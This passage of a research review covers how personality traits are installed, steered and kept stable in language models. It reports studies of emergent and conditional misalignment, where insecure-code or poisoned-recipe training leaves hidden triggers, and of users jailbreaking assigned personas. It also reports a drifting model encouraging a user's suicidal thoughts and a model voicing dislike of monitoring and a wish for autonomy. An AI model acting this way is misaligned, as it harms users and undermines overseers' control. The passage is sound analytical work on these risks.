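Training has no exact equivalent of a random-direction control, so the team trained a control adapter with the same procedure but with instructions not to vary on any of the five traits. This adapter still affected Gemma's frustration, and it changed how often Llama apologised for mistakes it hadn't made almost as much as the agreeableness amplifier did. Some of what looks like a personality effect therefore comes from the training procedure.

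Surprisingly, a less agreeable Llama complied with more harmful requests, perhaps because the training instructions included altruism in their definition of agreeableness. A more agreeable Llama resisted attempts to trick it into harmful answers but also refused too many harmless requests. Amplifying both agreeableness and conscientiousness kept most of this resistance, with few extra refusals of harmless requests.

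*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) describes a good test of whether calmer replies reflect more than a change of tone. The researchers gave the original model and their trained adapters identical conversation histories, written by the original model, so the adapters couldn't benefit from having been calmer earlier on. They also used probes, simple classifiers that estimate frustration and desperation from the model's activations. Every adapter lowered both estimates and reduced misbehavior.

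Tone doesn't seem to explain the better behaviour. Judged frustration was originally 4.63 out of 10. An adapter trained with calm narration lowered it by 1.47 points, and one trained with neutral narration lowered it by 0.68. But the two adapters reduced misbehaviour, originally at 64.7%, by similar amounts, 18.5 and 16.3 percentage points respectively. Most of the improvement also appeared after neutral histories, so the adapters seem to have improved behaviour in general, not just the response to having work rejected.

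### Training and steering on the same tests

*Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation* (Handa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares three methods on Gemma 2 2B: a prompt with examples of the traits, activation steering with a difference of means, and a rank-64 LoRA adapter. The first number in each table cell is the rise in how reliably a classifier detected the trait, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second is the change in MMLU accuracy, in percentage points.

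| Trait | Prompt | Steering | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.91; −6 | 0.64; −14 | 0.78; 0 |
| Agreeableness | 0.50; −7 | 0.44; −45 | 0.97; −13 |
| Neuroticism | 0.97; −8 | 0.50; −25 | 0.95; −15 |
| Openness | 0.24; −7 | 0.10; −3 | 0.21; −9 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.81; −7 | 0.29; −43 | 0.78; +1 |

The adapters produced more of every trait than steering did, and they reduced accuracy less for four of the five traits. The paper's abstract gives a different impression by describing fine-tuning as the method that degrades performance and steering as a competitive, lightweight option. In Llama 3 8B, the adapters reduced accuracy by at most 3 points, but there were no steering results to compare them with.

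A loss of 45 points is suspiciously large. Models of this size usually score around 50% to 60% on MMLU, and guessing gives 25%, so the steered model had probably stopped giving usable answers. That suggests the steering was too strong or the vector was poor. The classifier may also favour the adapters, because they were trained on the dataset behind the trait tests.

Feng and colleagues found that steering and fine-tuning performed about equally well, so the size of training's advantage depends on the model, the vectors and the test. A well-made vector can match an adapter on short personality questions, but it probably misses part of what training does. In the 134-trait draft, the activation shift from an adapter had an average cosine of 0.60 with the shift from a prompt for the same trait, and 0.34 with shifts from prompts for other traits. A direction extracted from prompts would therefore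 cover only about 36% of the trained shift's squared length (0.60²).

### Training a model to imitate its steered self

Distillation combines the two approaches. A steered model writes replies, and an unsteered copy learns to match its next-token probabilities on them. The copy then needs no steering. *Persona Vector Distillation in LLM Weights*, by an individual developer, describes doing this with an "evil" vector in Qwen 2.5 7B. The steered model scored 93.9 out of 100 for evil, compared with 89.1 for a copy trained with a rank-32 adapter and 91.2 for a fully fine-tuned copy.

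The post's nine evil scores for distilled models look like placeholders and shouldn't count as evidence. They are given to three decimal places, and in all nine the decimals are consecutive digits, as in 72.345, 84.567 and 89.123, which would almost never happen with real measurements.

The method is sound, but the post's explanation for the gap between steering and distillation isn't convincing. It suggests that steering affects each token according to context, while fixed weights can learn only an average effect. But the steering adds the same vector at every token of the reply, and a bias could store that vector. Distillation makes more sense as a way to confine the effect to the reply, because an adapter could learn to do that and a bias couldn't.

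### Choosing neurons or attention heads

Another way to limit side effects is to change fewer parts of the model. While the model runs, *DPN-LE* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes selected neurons, which are individual entries of the vector inside an MLP. It compares activations on 1,000 pairs of high-trait and low-trait texts and selects neurons whose difference is both consistent and among the largest 0.5% in their layer. It changes about 1,400 neurons per trait in Llama 3 8B, while an earlier method changed about 43,000.

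This counts as neuron editing, but it amounts to ordinary steering because the changes in each layer add up to one fixed vector, which a bias could store permanently. The same is true of steering a few chosen attention heads.

The new method's smaller edit seems to damage mathematical ability less. The original model solved 75.4% of the problems in a school-level test. With the earlier method, raising a trait reduced that score by an average of 16.0 points and lowering one reduced it by 40.8. With the new method, the average drops were 10.3 and 5.1 points. The new method lost slightly more than the earlier one on trivia questions, although a weighted version of it did better.

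The comparison makes the new method look better than it is, because the researchers measured personality and capability at different strengths. The new method's headline trait score is 9.11 out of 10, close to the earlier method's 9.43. But they ran the capability tests at a strength of 0.8, where the trait score was only 8.02, lower than the 8.69 from a simple prompt.

The method changes only the few neurons that differ most between high-trait and low-trait texts, so their small number does not mean that a trait resides in a few places. At layer 12, between 21% and 41% of all neurons, depending on the trait, differed between the two kinds of text by more than 0.8 standard deviations.

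An informal experiment from August 2026 used attention heads to repair a Qwen 2.5 7B model made unsafe by training on bad medical advice. A search over attention heads and slices of MLPs selected 17 heads in the middle layers. While the unsafe model answered a question, the experimenter replaced those heads' outputs with the original model's outputs for the same question. A judge model rated the replies to 36 new questions without being told which method had produced each one.

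| Method | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Unsafe model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 17 heads replaced | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| One direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Prompt asking for safe answers | 10 | 3 | 23 |

Removing one direction only partly repaired the model, much as in the earlier experiments on emergent misalignment. Replacing the heads worked far better, but the comparison is unfair because this method uses activity from the original model, which has to process every question, while removing a direction uses only the unsafe model.

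This repair is also hard to turn into a weight edit. The experimenter reports that training changed only the MLP output matrices. If so, the heads' weights are identical in both models, and copying them across would do nothing. The heads behave differently because the trained MLPs change their inputs.

The same experimenter also disabled components of an ordinary chat model to remove traits. Disabling 12 components lowered sycophancy on two-choice questions from 97% to 78% and barely affected the other traits measured. But when the experimenter disabled 17 components to reduce sycophancy, agreeableness and conscientiousness together, psychopathic answers rose from 9% to 35% and narcissistic ones from 20% to 36%. Accuracy on unrelated science questions fell by 7 points, so general damage to the model may explain some of the rise. The results are rough, since they come from one model and about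 150 questions per trait, but they suggest that a model's agreeable character may help suppress worse traits.

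## How well a trait holds across conversations and further changes

People use "persistent" for three different properties: weights that stay changed, a trait that shows in every context, and a trait that survives pressure. A weight edit guarantees only the first, because the changed numbers stay in the model's file until someone overwrites them. An edited model may be gloomy about birthday parties but neutral about spreadsheets. Or it may be gloomy about everything at first, then lose the gloom when a user argues with it, when the conversation runs long or when a developer trains it further. Most of the evidence on the last two properties comes from prompts, steering and trained characters.

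### Drift in ordinary conversations

Even the helpful assistant character, which developers work hardest to train, weakens in some conversations. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged its activations in each role. They subtracted the mean of these role averages from the model's average activations when it answers as itself. This gave a direction, the Assistant Axis, along which they could measure how close a model is to its usual character.

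Other language models then played the users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The three models stayed near their usual position while helping with coding and writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI self-awareness, without any deliberate jailbreak. In a separate case study, Llama drifted so far that it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

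A stored bias wouldn't prevent drift, because it raises every projection onto the trait's direction by the same amount. Suppose a model's projection onto a gloomy direction is 2.2 in a coding session and −1 with a playful user. A bias of 3 changes these to 5.2 and 2, so the model is still much less gloomy with the playful user. Allbert and colleagues' induction formula would make the two projections equal, but it would also erase every other difference along the direction.

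Lu and colleagues use a rule that falls between these two, called activation capping. For a direction $r$ of length 1 and a minimum level $\tau$, it changes the residual stream $h$ to

$$h' = h + \max(0,\ \tau - r^\top h)\,r$$

A minimum of 2 raises the reading of −1 to 2 and leaves the reading of 2.2 unchanged. They set the minimum near the assistant's typical level and applied the rule in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful replies to prompts that assign the model a harmful persona fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four capability tests. They chose the layers and the minimum based on results from these same tests, so the drop in harmful replies would probably be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

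An editor could use this rule to give a model a minimum level of gloom. Changing the output matrices can't reproduce the rule, because it acts only below a threshold. But one extra unit per layer could compute it by reading the stream along $-r$, adding $\tau$, setting negative results to zero and writing the result along $r$. Like adding a bias to Llama 3, this would require a small change to the architecture.

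Some moods may also weaken the assistant's character in general. When Lu and colleagues repeated their analysis with 240 traits in place of roles, the main axis ran from traits such as conscientious and calm to traits such as flippant and bitter. In another test, the models answered one question in a role and then received a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. An edit that installs bitterness might therefore weaken a model's safety training. The role matters too, since "demon" led to more harmful replies than "angel" even though the two are about equally far from the assistant.

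Lu and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users may not behave like real ones, and that the weights may hold parts of the assistant's character that don't show up in activations. So steady activations along a gloomy direction wouldn't prove that the model's manner is steady.

### Spread from one subject to another

A trait direction comes from a particular set of prompts, so an editor also needs to know whether the trait will appear on subjects those prompts don't cover. Most of the evidence comes from models that were trained to show a trait. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five open models to give unsafe advice or flatter users on one subject at a time, then measured the trait on other subjects.

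The rates on the two subjects followed a straight line after a probit transform, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. Writing $\Phi^{-1}$ for this transform, they found

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

When models were trained on unsafe medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself questions, a single line fitted the results for all five models and many training settings almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.97). Changing the learning rate or the weight decay mostly moved a model along the line, so these settings reduced the spread of the trait only by reducing the trait itself. Predictions were less accurate for a model left out of the fit, with a median $R^2$ of 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe advice.

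The choice of layers had more effect on the line. On the same pair of subjects, the slope $\beta$ was 0.63 when training changed only the first three layers and 0.37 when it changed only the last three. Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha$ is −1 for both. If 84% of the medical answers are unsafe, the steeper line predicts 36% on the other subject and the shallower one predicts 26%. If only 16% are unsafe, the predictions are 5% and 9%, so the shallower line predicts more spread. Training only the last layers therefore limits the trait's spread only once the model has learned the trait well. For flattery, the choice of layers made little difference, and the rate on new subjects was about the same as on the trained one.

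Mukherjee and colleagues also made steering vectors from safe and unsafe medical answers and added them to Qwen 2.5 14B, one layer at a time. Steering at a middle layer produced the most unsafe advice, on medicine and on other subjects, so a direction extracted from one subject can work on others. Unlike in training, the slope showed no consistent trend with depth, and late layers often had little effect on any subject. Storing a bias in a late layer therefore does not reliably confine a trait to certain subjects.

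### What later tokens read from earlier ones

Within a conversation, a trait may persist because each new message brings it out again, or because the model carries it forward from its own earlier replies. Lu and colleagues found that the content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in the model's next position on the Assistant Axis. This suggests that each message largely determines the character the model takes on next. But conversations usually stay on one subject, such as therapy, so the latest message also carries information about the earlier ones.

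Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, avoided this problem by changing a model's record of a conversation without changing the words. For every token, each attention head computes a key, which helps determine how strongly later tokens attend to it, and a value, which is the information they receive from it. The model stores both in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them.

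They used a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted into claiming to be conscious. They shifted the cache entries about 15% towards the assistant end of the axis, in 16 layers and only at the model's own earlier tokens. They then asked the model ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original cache and a "language model" every time with the altered one. On 12 further questions, a judge's score for the conscious persona fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9.

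Beckmann and Butlin call these results preliminary. Ten answers to one question in one conversation are close to ten repeats of a single test. The phrase "language model" may also come partly from the direction itself, because some of the ordinary replies used to define the Assistant Axis were given to prompts such as "You are a large language model". The answers to the 12 further questions, on experience, morality and safety, are better evidence that the character changed.

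If the cache carries a character forward, then a weight edit affects each new token in two ways. It changes the token's own residual stream, and it changes what the token reads from all the earlier ones. Suppose a stored bias adds $c\,r$ to the stream below some attention head whose value matrix is $W_V$. Leaving out rescaling, the layers in between and any change in where the head attends, the value for token $i$ changes from $W_V h_i$ to

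$$W_V(h_i + c\,r) = W_V h_i + c\,W_V r$$

The head averages the values using weights that add up to 1, so if a share $s$ of the weight falls on edited tokens, the average shifts by $s\,c\,W_V r$. A stored bias acts on every token, so $s$ is 1 from the start. When steering acts only on replies, $s$ is usually smaller at first and can grow as replies fill the conversation. Short tests with reply-only steering may therefore underestimate the effect of a stored trait.

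A stored bias could also affect how the model interprets the user. In another small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin kept Qwen's replies near the assistant end of the axis and found that the readings on the user's messages hardly changed. The axis seems to reflect the user during those messages, much as Claude's emotion vectors reflect whoever is speaking. A gloomy bias might therefore make a model treat cheerful users as gloomy and try to console them. Asking the edited model to describe the user's mood would be an easy test.

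### Instructions and users that push back

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used the test from Lambert's lecture to try to make Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B break character. They tested 11 characters, such as sarcastic, remorseful and nonchalant. They told each model to ignore any role-play and answer in a way that felt true to its real identity, and a classifier then predicted which character had written each reply. Training preserved the characters best on average. Steering preserved them much better than prompts in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen.

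The instruction asks the model to be itself, so the test measures the model's default character. Telling a sarcastic model to be sincere would be a harder test. If the steering acted at every token, a bias that stores the same vector would get exactly the same scores, including the poor ones in Qwen. The classifier may also score steering too highly, because exaggerated replies are easy to recognise. One steered sarcastic reply about vaccines turned into capital letters and one hyphenated phrase after another. A judge model found the trained characters more coherent than the steered ones in 78–94% of comparisons.

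Earlier text can also pull a model out of character. In a second test, Maiya and colleagues had the original model write the first reply, then asked a trained model to say more. In the first of two training stages, the model learns to prefer in-character answers from a larger model. In the second, it trains on 12,000 of its own self-descriptions and conversations with itself. The classifier's F1 score for recognising the character (1 is perfect) was between 0.66 and 0.84 after the first stage, and between 0.86 and 0.95 after both. The improvement may come partly from practice with long conversations, since 2,000 of the transcripts have ten turns. A computed edit includes no such practice. A model swapped in halfway through a conversation would face the same problem, because it recomputes the cache with its new weights but still reads the old model's replies.

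Users can change a model's assigned personality with their messages alone. In *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used system prompts to give eight models a personality, then added user messages that implied the opposite one. The models' Big Five scores moved towards the opposite extreme, in some cases almost all the way. In tests on GPT-4o, the shifts grew with the number of turns. Filling the conversation with unrelated text hardly changed the scores.

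The model's behaviour seems to change less than its questionnaire answers do. The shift was often around 80% of the possible range on questionnaires, but at most about 30% in realistic tutoring, customer-support and mental-health scenarios.

Sandhan and colleagues hypothesise that a model's personality emerges from context and isn't fixed in its weights. Their experiments can't show this for edited models, because every personality they tried to change came from a system prompt, which is itself context. The closest test is ChatHaruhi, a role-playing model fine-tuned on fixed characters. Its scores on one of the questionnaires shifted by 45% of the possible range, compared with 70–96% for the other seven models. This may mean a trained personality resists change better, but ChatHaruhi also retrieves stored text about its characters while it runs, which could have the same effect.

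### Further training and hidden triggers

Further training can break the guarantee of a removal edit in a single step. Let $W'$ be an edited matrix, so that $r^\top W' = 0$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the matrix's output for an input $x$. A step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the matrix to $W' - \eta\, g x^\top$, and then

$$r^\top (W' - \eta\, g x^\top) = -\eta\,(r^\top g)\,x^\top$$

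After the projection, further training can let the matrix write along the trait direction $r$ again, unless a small change in the output along $r$ would make no difference to the loss. Whether the trait comes back depends on whether expressing it lowers the loss on the new data. A developer can repeat the projection after training to stop the matrix from writing along $r$, though by then the trait may lie along a slightly different direction.

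Further training can remove an installed trait even if the edit stays in the weights. Suppose a stored bias adds $3r$, which makes the model gloomy, and the developer then trains the model on cheerful replies. Another layer may learn to add $-3r$, which cancels the bias. If it learns to do this only on text that resembles the new training data, the model will still be gloomy on other text.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in misaligned models. In *Conditional misalignment*, they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The models could then give aligned answers to the standard test questions but misaligned ones when a prompt resembled the code training, for example by asking for the answer as a Python string.

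They also mixed the two kinds of data in one training run. When 20% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% of the same questions with a code-like system prompt. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was poisonous fish recipes and the rest was harmless recipes. That model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, and never when the trip was a road trip.

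These models learned their bad behaviour from examples, so they could also learn when to show it. A computed edit has no training examples to tie it to a trigger, but later training might suppress an edited model's gloom in ordinary chat and leave it in, say, code comments or medical summaries. Tests that used only chat would miss the remaining gloom.

Nadaf reports a similar warning sign after a weight edit that partly removed the misalignment persona. The edited model's preference for misaligned answers, measured by log-probabilities, rose when Nadaf gave it a trigger prompt that presented bad behaviour as expected. The reported rise is above Nadaf's threshold for renewed misalignment in the main text but below it in the appendix.

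Calling this a return of misalignment would be an overstatement, because the model wasn't misaligned before the edit and Nadaf didn't have it write any answers in this test. The rise may also have nothing to do with the edit, since Nadaf reports no result for the unedited model with the same prompt. Dubiński and colleagues' work is a much stronger reason to test an edited model on unusual prompts as well as ordinary ones.

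### The missing test of an edited personality

None of the studies discussed here tests a personality installed by weight orthogonalization in these ways. The published MopeyMule conversations have no system prompt and run for only a few turns, so they can't show whether the model would stay gloomy if told to be cheerful or after further training.

A good experiment would compare four gloomy versions of Llama 3 8B: one with amplified weights, one with a stored bias, one with a system prompt and one with a trained adapter. A fifth version, with a random bias the same size as the stored bias, would serve as a control. The experimenter would first adjust the four gloomy versions until they were equally gloomy when answering ordinary single questions. Otherwise the gloomiest version would seem the most persistent just because it started with more gloom.

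Each version would then have 15-turn conversations about coding, writing, personal problems and good news. The experimenter would tell it to be cheerful, and would also have it continue conversations in which the original Llama 3 had written cheerful replies. Finally, the experimenter would train each version further on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 ordinary chats, and after each amount would measure the trait again, both on chat and on subjects absent from the new data. The scores should include only coherent replies, and should also cover numerical judgements of the kind suggested earlier for MopeyMule, such as a new business's odds of survival.

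Going by the algebra, amplifying the weights would probably give the most uneven results, because it can make a cheerful conversation more cheerful. A stored bias should keep the model gloomier than the original in most contexts, though its mood could still drift. Telling the model to be cheerful would be the most informative part of the experiment if the experimenter also recorded the projection onto the gloomy direction. If the replies became cheerful while the projection stayed high, the model must have some other way to set its tone.

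## Where trait directions come from and what they say about character

A language model can write in character before developers train it to be an assistant. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, the model learns to predict the next token in web pages, books and code. Developers then turn this base model into a chatbot with further training, called post-training. An edit like MopeyMule's would alter something the developers had built if trait directions came only from post-training, but it would rely on the model's general knowledge of how gloomy people write if they came from pretraining.

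### Directions for evil appear almost at once

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* looked for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous trait directions in 17 checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3 7B, spanning 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens of training. Base models don't follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex as malicious or kind, wrote the start of a sentence about him ("If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet") and let the model finish it. They then filtered the continuations with a judge model and took a difference of means, as in the usual persona vector method.

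The first usable vectors came from the checkpoint at about 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of pretraining. The directions may have formed even earlier, but text from earlier checkpoints was too poor to pass the filter. The evil vector already had roughly its full steering effect at that first usable checkpoint. By 21 billion tokens the sycophantic and impolite vectors also worked well, but the humour vector barely worked even at the end of pretraining. The researchers suggest this is because malice is common online and easy to write, while jokes take skills that the model was still learning.

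After 21 billion tokens of training, the unsteered model wrote that Alex would deal with business competitors by producing things nobody else could. With the evil vector added, it wrote that the only way to get rid of them was to kill them. Random vectors of the same length and vectors from the same continuations with shuffled "evil" and "kind" labels had little effect. The real vectors' effects were three to ten times as large.

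The effects were still modest. In the fully pretrained base model, the evil vector raised the average evil score from 1.5 to 12.7 out of 100. The scores varied widely, so a minority of continuations probably became very evil while most hardly changed.

The directions also moved during training. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the vectors for the same traits at the end of pretraining. The paper calls these the same direction, which is a stretch, although 0.3 is far above chance. Even in the final model, evil vectors from character descriptions, dialogues and short stories had cosines below 0.5 with one another, and each could make the other kinds of text more evil. If two such vectors have a cosine of 0.45, deleting one direction leaves the other with 89% of its length (√(1 − 0.45²) = 0.89), so an editor who removes the evil direction found in descriptions may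 leave most of the one found in stories.

### What survives assistant training

Vectors from early checkpoints steered the finished OLMo assistant, and those from later checkpoints steered it more strongly. But the researchers used large vectors. The one for evil, added at the tokens of the reply, was 0.55 times as long as the average residual stream vector.

OLMo's post-training had three stages. The first, training on example replies, weakened only the impolite vector's effect. The second, which trains the model to prefer better replies to worse ones, weakened the effects of the evil and sycophantic vectors. The last, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, had little further effect. The researchers conclude that pretraining creates the directions and post-training adjusts how strongly the model expresses them.

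Results from the second model, Apertus 8B, support this less well. Its earliest public checkpoint, at 1.4% of pretraining, already had usable vectors. But evil vectors taken from checkpoints before 13 trillion of its 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant. For that trait, either the direction kept changing until late in pretraining or assistant training stopped the later layers from responding to the older version.

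Other work suggests that trait directions form during pretraining. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that simple classifiers could detect emotion in the activations of base models as accurately as in their chat versions, and the pain direction from the removal experiments exists in base models too. The misalignment subspace that Nadaf found before any bad training is weaker evidence because it came from a chat model, so it could have formed during either pretraining or chat training.

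A model that has a trait direction early in training may not yet behave accordingly. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tried to build good values into an assistant character from the first token of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on a test of those values and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that chance could explain. Most of the gap between the two models appeared only after post-training.

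### The persona selection model

If a base model can already represent many characters, assistant training may mostly select among them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this idea in *The Persona Selection Model* and credit it to several earlier writers. In their account, predicting text written by people requires modelling people, so a base model learns to simulate a huge range of characters. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant.

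In its formal statement, the persona selection model treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. For a request $x$ and a reply $y$,

$$P(\text{character} \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, \text{character})\; P(\text{character})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model initially assigns a 90% probability to the Assistant being a careful programmer and 10% to it being a saboteur. A careful programmer answers an ordinary request with insecure code 1% of the time, and a saboteur 50% of the time. After one insecure example, Bayes' rule gives the saboteur a probability of 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.009), or about 85%. A saboteur would also give bad medical advice, so the calculation predicts emergent misalignment.

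If the user asks for insecure code, perhaps for a security course, and both characters would supply it half the time, the example no longer distinguishes them and the saboteur's probability stays at 10%. Developers have likewise found that training on the same insecure code does much less harm when the prompts request it.

Marks and colleagues also cite some odder evidence. A model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were the 19th century. For example, it answered that the United States has 38 states. When explaining why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes about "our ancestors". Marks and colleagues also point out that the Assistant Axis exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful human characters.

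The model's predictions are loose, so examples like these could not easily refute it. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) proposes a sharper test, in which researchers see how much of a finished assistant's behaviour they can work out by studying only its base model. If post-training merely selects a character, they should be able to work out a lot of it.

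The Assistant character probably doesn't explain everything the model does. Marks and colleagues describe a prompt in which a user tells Claude that a coin toss will decide its next task. Heads means a dice problem, and tails means planning to poison a city's water. Asked to continue the user's text, Sonnet 4.5 predicted heads with 88% probability and tails with 1%. Over many such prompts, its base model usually gave heads and tails about equal odds. So post-training had changed how the model predicts text that isn't the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, but they leave open whether the model has goals of its own outside any character.

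This account doesn't explain computed weight edits as well. Training on gloomy replies gives the model evidence that the Assistant is a gloomy person, with the other traits gloomy people tend to have. Adding a gloomy direction to the weights gives no such evidence, so any change in other traits has to come from what the direction already overlaps with, from how the later layers respond to it, or from the model reading its own gloomy replies.

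### Three hypotheses about personas

Beckmann and Butlin ask how characters might be organised inside a model, and they set out three hypotheses.

The strongest claim about a single direction is that activating it brings out a wide range of behaviour the model has already learned. The main evidence is emergent misalignment. In one experiment that Beckmann and Butlin describe, researchers trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes all of a folder's files. When they later asked the model whom it would invite to dinner, it chose Hitler. Training on file deletion can't have taught it anything about dinner guests, so its weights must already have linked the two behaviours.

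They add that steering works best in the middle layers and hardly at all in the late ones. This is consistent with the direction controlling which later computations run, but any vector added in a late layer has few layers left to influence, whether or not it acts as a gateway.

They next hypothesize that trait directions form a space with few dimensions. The evidence comes from the 275 roles that Lu and colleagues used to find the Assistant Axis. Four dimensions account for 70% of the variation among the roles in Gemma 2 27B, eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The main dimension orders the roles almost identically in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

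Beckmann and Butlin admit that this is one study of a limited set of roles. Each role's position is also an average over many answers, which removes most of the information about how the character behaves in particular situations. A detective and a judge may have similar averages and still respond very differently to a confession.

The last hypothesis is that this space contains separate regions that a model tends to enter and stay in. Beckmann and Butlin propose three: the assistant, an "evil" character, and a character that claims to be conscious. After training on only 600 short question-and-answer pairs in which it claims to be conscious, a model also expressed dislike of monitoring and a desire for autonomy, though the pairs didn't cover those subjects.

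The evidence cited for the evil region is that models trained on bad medical advice and on dangerous sports advice moved in similar directions. Nadaf also found that the misalignment directions of three models trained on medical, financial and sports advice had a similarity of 0.90, against a baseline of 0.11. However, all of these models learned from bad advice. Drake and Eberstadt's directions for insecure code and bad medical advice overlapped little, so there may be more than one evil direction.

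Sharp borders between regions are the least supported part of the hypothesis. Models drift away from the assistant character gradually over a conversation, as they also would if there were no regions. A better test would start a model at many points between two characters and check whether it moves towards the nearer one or stays where it started.

### Is the Assistant just one more character?

An edit that adds gloominess could replace the Assistant with a gloomy character, or it could keep the Assistant and make it act gloomy. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to tell these apart using sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a few active directions, called features, from a long learned list.

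The researchers gave Gemma 3 4B thousands of emotional messages, either with no system prompt or with one that assigned it the role of a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog named Poppy. They also had the model write stories about other characters. They steered with each feature and read the results to learn what it does.

Many of the Assistant's features stayed active when the model played a role. A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of the replies of every role, including the dog. Another that makes the model describe itself as artificial was active in 47% to 98.9%, depending on the role. In stories, nearly all of these Assistant features were active at most 2.2% of the time. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role adds to the Assistant instead of replacing it, whereas a story character lacks the Assistant's core.

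Part of the contrast may come from the prompts. The Assistant and the roles both answered an emotional user, but the story requests had no such user. A feature for validating emotions could activate when the user is upset, whoever is answering. Danilov and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that strengthening most of these features changed how the roles behaved but not how the story characters did.

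They also found two features that seem to switch the model from describing a character to speaking as one. The clearer one was active in 7.7% of ordinary Assistant samples and over 90% of samples for each role. With the features suppressed, the model sounded like an assistant doing an impression of the role. Strong emotion from a user could activate them even when the model had no role to play. When users expressed stress, for example, one of them was active in up to 23% of samples, and the Assistant sometimes became theatrical.

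In Llama 3.1 8B, Danilov and colleagues found a similar feature that was never active for the Assistant and was active in at least 99.8% of samples for each role. A developer could test the idea that MopeyMule has a "prompt" in its weights by applying the MopeyMule recipe to that model and checking the feature. If the feature became active, the gloom would look like role-play. If it stayed inactive while the replies were gloomy, the edit would have changed the Assistant itself.

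### The case that character is shallow

The best argument that a model's character is shallow is that a small edit can change its whole manner. A persona vector comes from a few prompts and questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, it has 4,096 numbers, about one for every two million weights in the model. Adding it changes replies even on subjects that weren't in the prompts, which random vectors of the same length generally don't do. Trained edits can be almost as simple. *Persona Cartography* installed traits with rank-1 adapters.

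A system prompt can also override the change. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) steered a model's answers to multiple-choice personality questions from one extreme to the other. But when the system prompt described a character, the answers matched the description, and steering had no effect at any strength. If a short description can outweigh strong steering, it's hard to see the trait as firmly built into the model.

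On this view, an assistant's politeness is one of many possible settings. Post-training produced it, and anyone with access to the weights can change it in an afternoon.

### A switch is smaller than the machine

The best reply is that the vector only selects behaviour that a much larger learned structure produces, much as a switch on a washing machine starts a wool programme that is stored elsewhere in the machine.

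MopeyMule's reply about the superhero party includes the detail that a niece will stain her cape. The direction can't contain that detail, because it is an average over many requests and would fit in 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number. The model had to infer what a gloomy person would say about a cape from what it had learned about children, parties and pessimism. Beckmann and Butlin make the same argument about emergent misalignment, where narrow training produces detailed bad behaviour that wasn't in the training data.

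A small vector can install a trait, which shows that the trait is easy to select, but the trait itself may still be complex.

The reply also has a weakness, because the large structure may not belong to the trait. An actor told to "play it gloomy" needs no further direction because he already knows how to act, and he uses the same skill in every other part. Beckmann and Butlin themselves suggest that personas largely share the same circuits, and that trait directions adjust how those circuits run. If so, the deep part of a model is its general ability to write characters, and gloom is a small adjustment to that ability.

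Steering a series of checkpoints with one fixed vector would help separate the vector's contribution from the model's. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* applied early vectors to later models, but this test needs a vector from late in training applied to earlier checkpoints. If the replies became more detailed and apt with training, the improvement would have to come from the model, because the vector stayed the same.

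The removal experiments suggest that more than one mechanism can often produce the same trait, although incomplete edits could explain many of the partial failures. In a preliminary check, Danilov and colleagues similarly found that deleting a single feature rarely changed the behaviour that strengthening it produced. Their explanation is that several features may carry the same information and that the model can recover it from other tokens. Deleting one feature is a much weaker intervention than removing a direction from every layer, so their result doesn't show that full weight orthogonalization would fail.

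A trait can be shallow in that one direction may be enough to bring it out, and also deep in that many different directions can do so and much of the model takes part in expressing it.

### Is manner easier to move than values?

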